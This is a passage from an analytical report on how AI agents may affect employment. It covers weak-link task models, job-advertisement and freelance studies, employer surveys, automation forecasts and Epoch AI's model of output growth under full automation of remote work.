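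| Agents do all five, but succeed only half the time at the fifth | $48,000 |

The agents are better than people at four of the five steps, but the wholesaler would still lose about $38,000 by giving them the remaining step, unless the person who does it costs more than that. The person's skill also becomes more valuable when agents do the other four steps. Raising the success rate at the person's step from 80 to 90 percent then adds about $9,600, compared with about $6,600 when people do all five.

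Weak-link models deal with quantity instead of quality. Suppose an analyst works 160 hours a month, spending 128 on producing reports and 32 on finding out what managers need, and every report requires both in the same proportion. If agents cut the time the analyst spends on a share *s* of the work to 1/*a* of what it was, the analyst can deliver more reports by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*a*)

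Here *s* is 0.8. The analyst can deliver 3.6 times as many reports if production time falls to a tenth, and 4.8 times as many if it falls to a hundredth. The factor can't exceed five, however good the agents become, because the conversations with managers still take 32 hours.

This does not guarantee anyone's job. If the wholesaler has five analysts and wants no more reports than before, it may eventually need only one. If cheap reports lead managers to ask for five times as many, it still needs all five. Neither outcome involves automating a whole job, so a count of fully automated jobs could miss most of the effect on employment.

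### Duties that tests leave out

Most tests of agents begin after someone has decided what work to request. A branch manager who asks an analyst for sales figures may really want to know whether to close a depot, and the analyst might learn this over lunch. The analyst also has to get finance and the sales team to agree on what counts as a sale. If the figures turn out to be wrong, the analyst has to explain why and could lose their job.

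OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists several reasons an occupation may survive even when AI can do many of its tasks. The work may require accountability, physical presence or judgement, customers may want to deal with a person, and lower costs may increase demand.

The need for someone to be accountable probably protects fewer jobs than it seems to. One manager could be accountable for the work of ten agents, and an agent's supplier could agree by contract to pay for its mistakes. Finding out what people want looks harder to automate, because an agent that can ask questions must also detect when it needs to ask them.

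New duties can also become important as agents take over old ones. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) considers what would happen if AI became better than the staff at preparing podcast questions. The hosts would still have to understand the questions and ask good follow-ups during the recording. The piece warns that people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do that task will usually expect automation too early.

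Experience with OpenAI's GDPval test supports this warning. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that by March 2026, experts rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's in 83 percent of comparisons. If such tasks made up most of a job, employers should have begun to need noticeably fewer people, but few have reported this.

### Reorganising the firm around agents

One reply is that firms designed today's jobs for people and will redesign them for agents. The wholesaler has an analyst write a monthly report because its managers can't query the database themselves. If every manager could ask an agent for figures at any time, the firm might drop the report and most of the meetings about it. It could then do without an analyst even if no agent could do the analyst's whole job. A new competitor could work this way from the start, and Tawil notes that people who expect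 rapid job losses also expect such competitors to speed up the losses.

Some evidence suggests that the boundaries between jobs are already moving. Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) describes a study of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from US business users. After the researchers removed generic tasks such as writing emails, about 44 percent of the requests tied to an occupation concerned the work of a profession other than the user's. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that people come to use AI regularly for some of these tasks, so jobs could broaden without a change in title.

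The messages cannot show whether specialists lost work. A salesperson who asks about contract law might be avoiding a lawyer's fee, preparing to meet a lawyer, or asking something that was never worth paying a lawyer to answer. Reorganising can also create new weak steps. If ten managers each get their own figures, somebody has to notice when two of them have different totals for June.

### Job advertisements

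*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on agents and hiring. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. The paper counts a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling a tool, such as a database query.

They then measured how closely each listed US company's share price followed the weekly growth in agentic use, after allowing for market-wide movements. A company counts as more exposed if its shares tend to do better when agentic use grows faster. They compared exposure with later hiring, using 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 companies. Each additional standard deviation of exposure predicted 2.11 percent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.20 percent lower growth over nine.

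A change in a company's prospects could affect both its share price and its hiring, so the researchers looked at what happened after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of its coding agent, in September 2025. They used each company's exposure from just before the release. Until then, hiring trends had not differed clearly between more and less exposed companies. Over the following six months, each additional standard deviation of exposure predicted 4.73 percent lower growth in job advertisements. Allowing for exposure to AI in general reduced this to 4.15 percent, or about 82 of the 2,006 jobs an average company would advertise in that time. The decline came mainly from non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

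The comparison is careful, but it does not establish that agents did the missing work, because the exposure measure comes from share prices, not from records of which companies used agents. Consumer durables and telecommunications had the highest average exposure, and neither is an obvious sector for agents to replace staff in first. More exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, which gives the measure some support.

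The timing is also hard to explain if agents were replacing people directly. The estimated gap fell from 7.6 percent in January 2026 to about 5.4 percent in June, while agentic use on OpenRouter grew 13-fold. Companies may have hired less because they expected agents to do more of the work soon, or the apparent narrowing may be noise, since the monthly estimates are imprecise. The study compares companies with each other, so it cannot estimate the total effect on the economy, and it leaves out private firms.

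According to Tawil, a November 2025 study by Stanford researchers found a similar pattern by age, with a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI and no such decline among older workers. The study compares employment before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and much of that period came before agents were useful, so it is better evidence about AI in general than about agents.

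### Freelance work

A client can stop buying freelance work without dismissing anyone, so freelance markets may react to AI sooner than employers do. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' profiles, education, job histories and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful.

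Agents probably caused little of this decline. As late as October 2025, even the best agent failed almost all the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients more likely used chatbots to do small jobs themselves, or decided that a cheaper freelancer with a chatbot was good enough.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, emphasises the work that AI creates. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related projects had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects in the same subcategory and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days. AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger but not much better paid per hour.

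Both companies have an interest in this result, since OpenAI sells AI and Upwork needs clients to keep hiring. A larger problem is that projects clients give to agents without ever posting them appear in neither of the groups being compared. The study can describe the AI-related work that clients still buy from people, but it cannot measure how much work agents have taken from freelancers.

### What employers and workers report

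In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives saw no effect from it on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected, on average, that AI would cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

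The US Census Bureau got a similar answer when it asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. In the survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent reported no change, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

These surveys treat AI as a single category, so their results do not distinguish agents from chatbots. They also mostly cover the time before agents were widely used. Agentic responses made up 8.5 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later.

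The survey answers are compatible with the decline in job advertisements. Suppose a company normally hires the equivalent of 10 percent of its workforce every six months, and now hires 5 percent fewer people. If departures continue at the old rate, it has 0.5 percent fewer staff after six months than it otherwise would. An executive could easily call that no change, even though it is harder for young people to get hired.

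Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that in a poll of 1,250 employed adults, about 3 percent had been affected by AI-related job loss and 6 percent had moved into roles that AI created. Because the poll covered only people with jobs, it missed anyone who had lost one and not found another. Companies' announcements, by contrast, may overstate job losses from AI. According to Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), some firms have cut jobs and cited AI even though most executives see no productivity gain from it.

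### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they predict different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended | Agents succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a working month | About September 2027 |
| The same trend with a stricter standard | Agents succeed 99 percent of the time at those tasks | Between mid-2029 and September 2030 |
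| Epoch AI's staff writer, February 2026 | AI does three tasks from the writer's job well enough to use | Even odds for each task by dates from late 2027 to early 2029 |
| The same writer | AI does the writer's whole job | A handful of years after 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, cited by Tawil | AI displaces half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Within one to five years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, as Tawil describes them | AI gradually displaces some work and assists with the rest | Several decades or longer |

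The first two rows assume that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. The range in the second row depends on whether an agent's failure rate stays constant or falls during a task. Both rows concern software tasks with checkable answers, so neither gives a date for all remote work.

Cotra offers a reason to think that agents are closer to automating whole jobs than they seem. Few projects require a year of continuous thought, and most can be divided among several people. Once agents consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide much larger projects among the others. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far better records than people do.

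A writer at Epoch AI expects slower progress on work that is hard to score or requires using a graphical interface. Of three tasks, the writer expects AI to first manage rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, which would take a person several days. The second is moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. This takes the writer only about two hours, but they give AI even odds of doing it by mid-2028. The last is writing a publishable article from supplied data. Labs also have more to gain from automating software engineering than writing, because the US has about 1.7 million software engineers with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly half that pay.

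Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil at Mechanize think the pace of automation depends on how soon developers can build thousands of varied training environments. If they are right, progress could speed up sharply, but only once those environments exist.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect agents to spread slowly. According to Tawil, their camp thinks that agents will remain brittle in unusual cases and will not learn well on the job, and that adoption will be slow because firms take a long time to change how they work. Amodei and others who expect rapid job losses think that better models will overcome many of these weaknesses, and that employers will adopt agents quickly because they cost less than people.

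Some earlier forecasts of capability were too slow. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected month-long horizons in 2028 at the earliest, but at the current pace they would arrive in 2027. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but in March she decided this was much too low and raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is far closer to her first forecast, but METR measured it on new, harder tasks, so it doesn't cleanly test either forecast.

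Slow diffusion has so far been the better prediction for employment. It seems less accurate for the adoption of agents, at least among early users. Agentic use on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, though token counts don't measure useful work. Amodei's forecast still has years to run, and the decline in junior hiring is at least in the direction he predicted.

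### How much output would grow

Epoch AI has also estimated what would happen to the US economy if AI automated all remote work and nothing else. Its model combines remote work *R* and non-remote work *N* into total output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* × [*αR*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The share of work that people can do remotely, *α*, starts at 34 percent. *A* is a general measure of productivity. The most important number is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Epoch AI represents automation as a 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in *R*, and assumes that half the people AI displaces move to non-remote work, which raises *N* by 26 percent.

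If *R* and *N* both start at 1, a 100-fold increase in remote work has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in output if half the displaced people move | If none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 17 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 31 times | 31 times |

Epoch AI models two scenarios and summarises the results as a doubling of output with an elasticity of 0.5 and a more than tenfold increase with an elasticity of 10. At 0.5, the economy behaves like a weak-link model. Even unlimited remote work could not raise output above 1.9 times its present level, because building, nursing and other physical work would limit it. There is no such ceiling when the elasticity is above 1.

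Epoch AI considers the high scenario more likely, largely because of evidence from the pandemic. About a third of US workers shifted to remote work, but output fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the model to such data gives an elasticity of 12.9, which Epoch AI treats with great caution. It also draws on research into how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, which suggests a value of around 4. The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods.

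The shift to remote work during the pandemic is weak evidence for a high elasticity of substitution. A bookkeeper who moves to a spare bedroom still does bookkeeping, so the shift shows that location mattered less than expected, not that extra bookkeeping can replace nursing. Epoch AI considers a similar objection and replies that, if it holds, more work must be remote than its figure of 34 percent, so automation would still have a very large effect. This reply supports a doubling of output better than tenfold growth. Even if half of all work were remote, output could only triple with an elasticity of 0.5. The evidence on skilled and unskilled workers is more relevant, but economists have never observed a 100-fold change in the ratio between them.

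The estimate also assumes that remote work no longer needs people. Suppose instead that every remote job were like the analyst's, with a fifth of the work still requiring a person. The number of people available would then limit remote work to five times its present level, however many agents ran in data centres. If everyone stayed in their current kind of work, output would grow to between 1.4 and 2.3 times its present level across Epoch AI's range of elasticities, instead of as much as 31 times.
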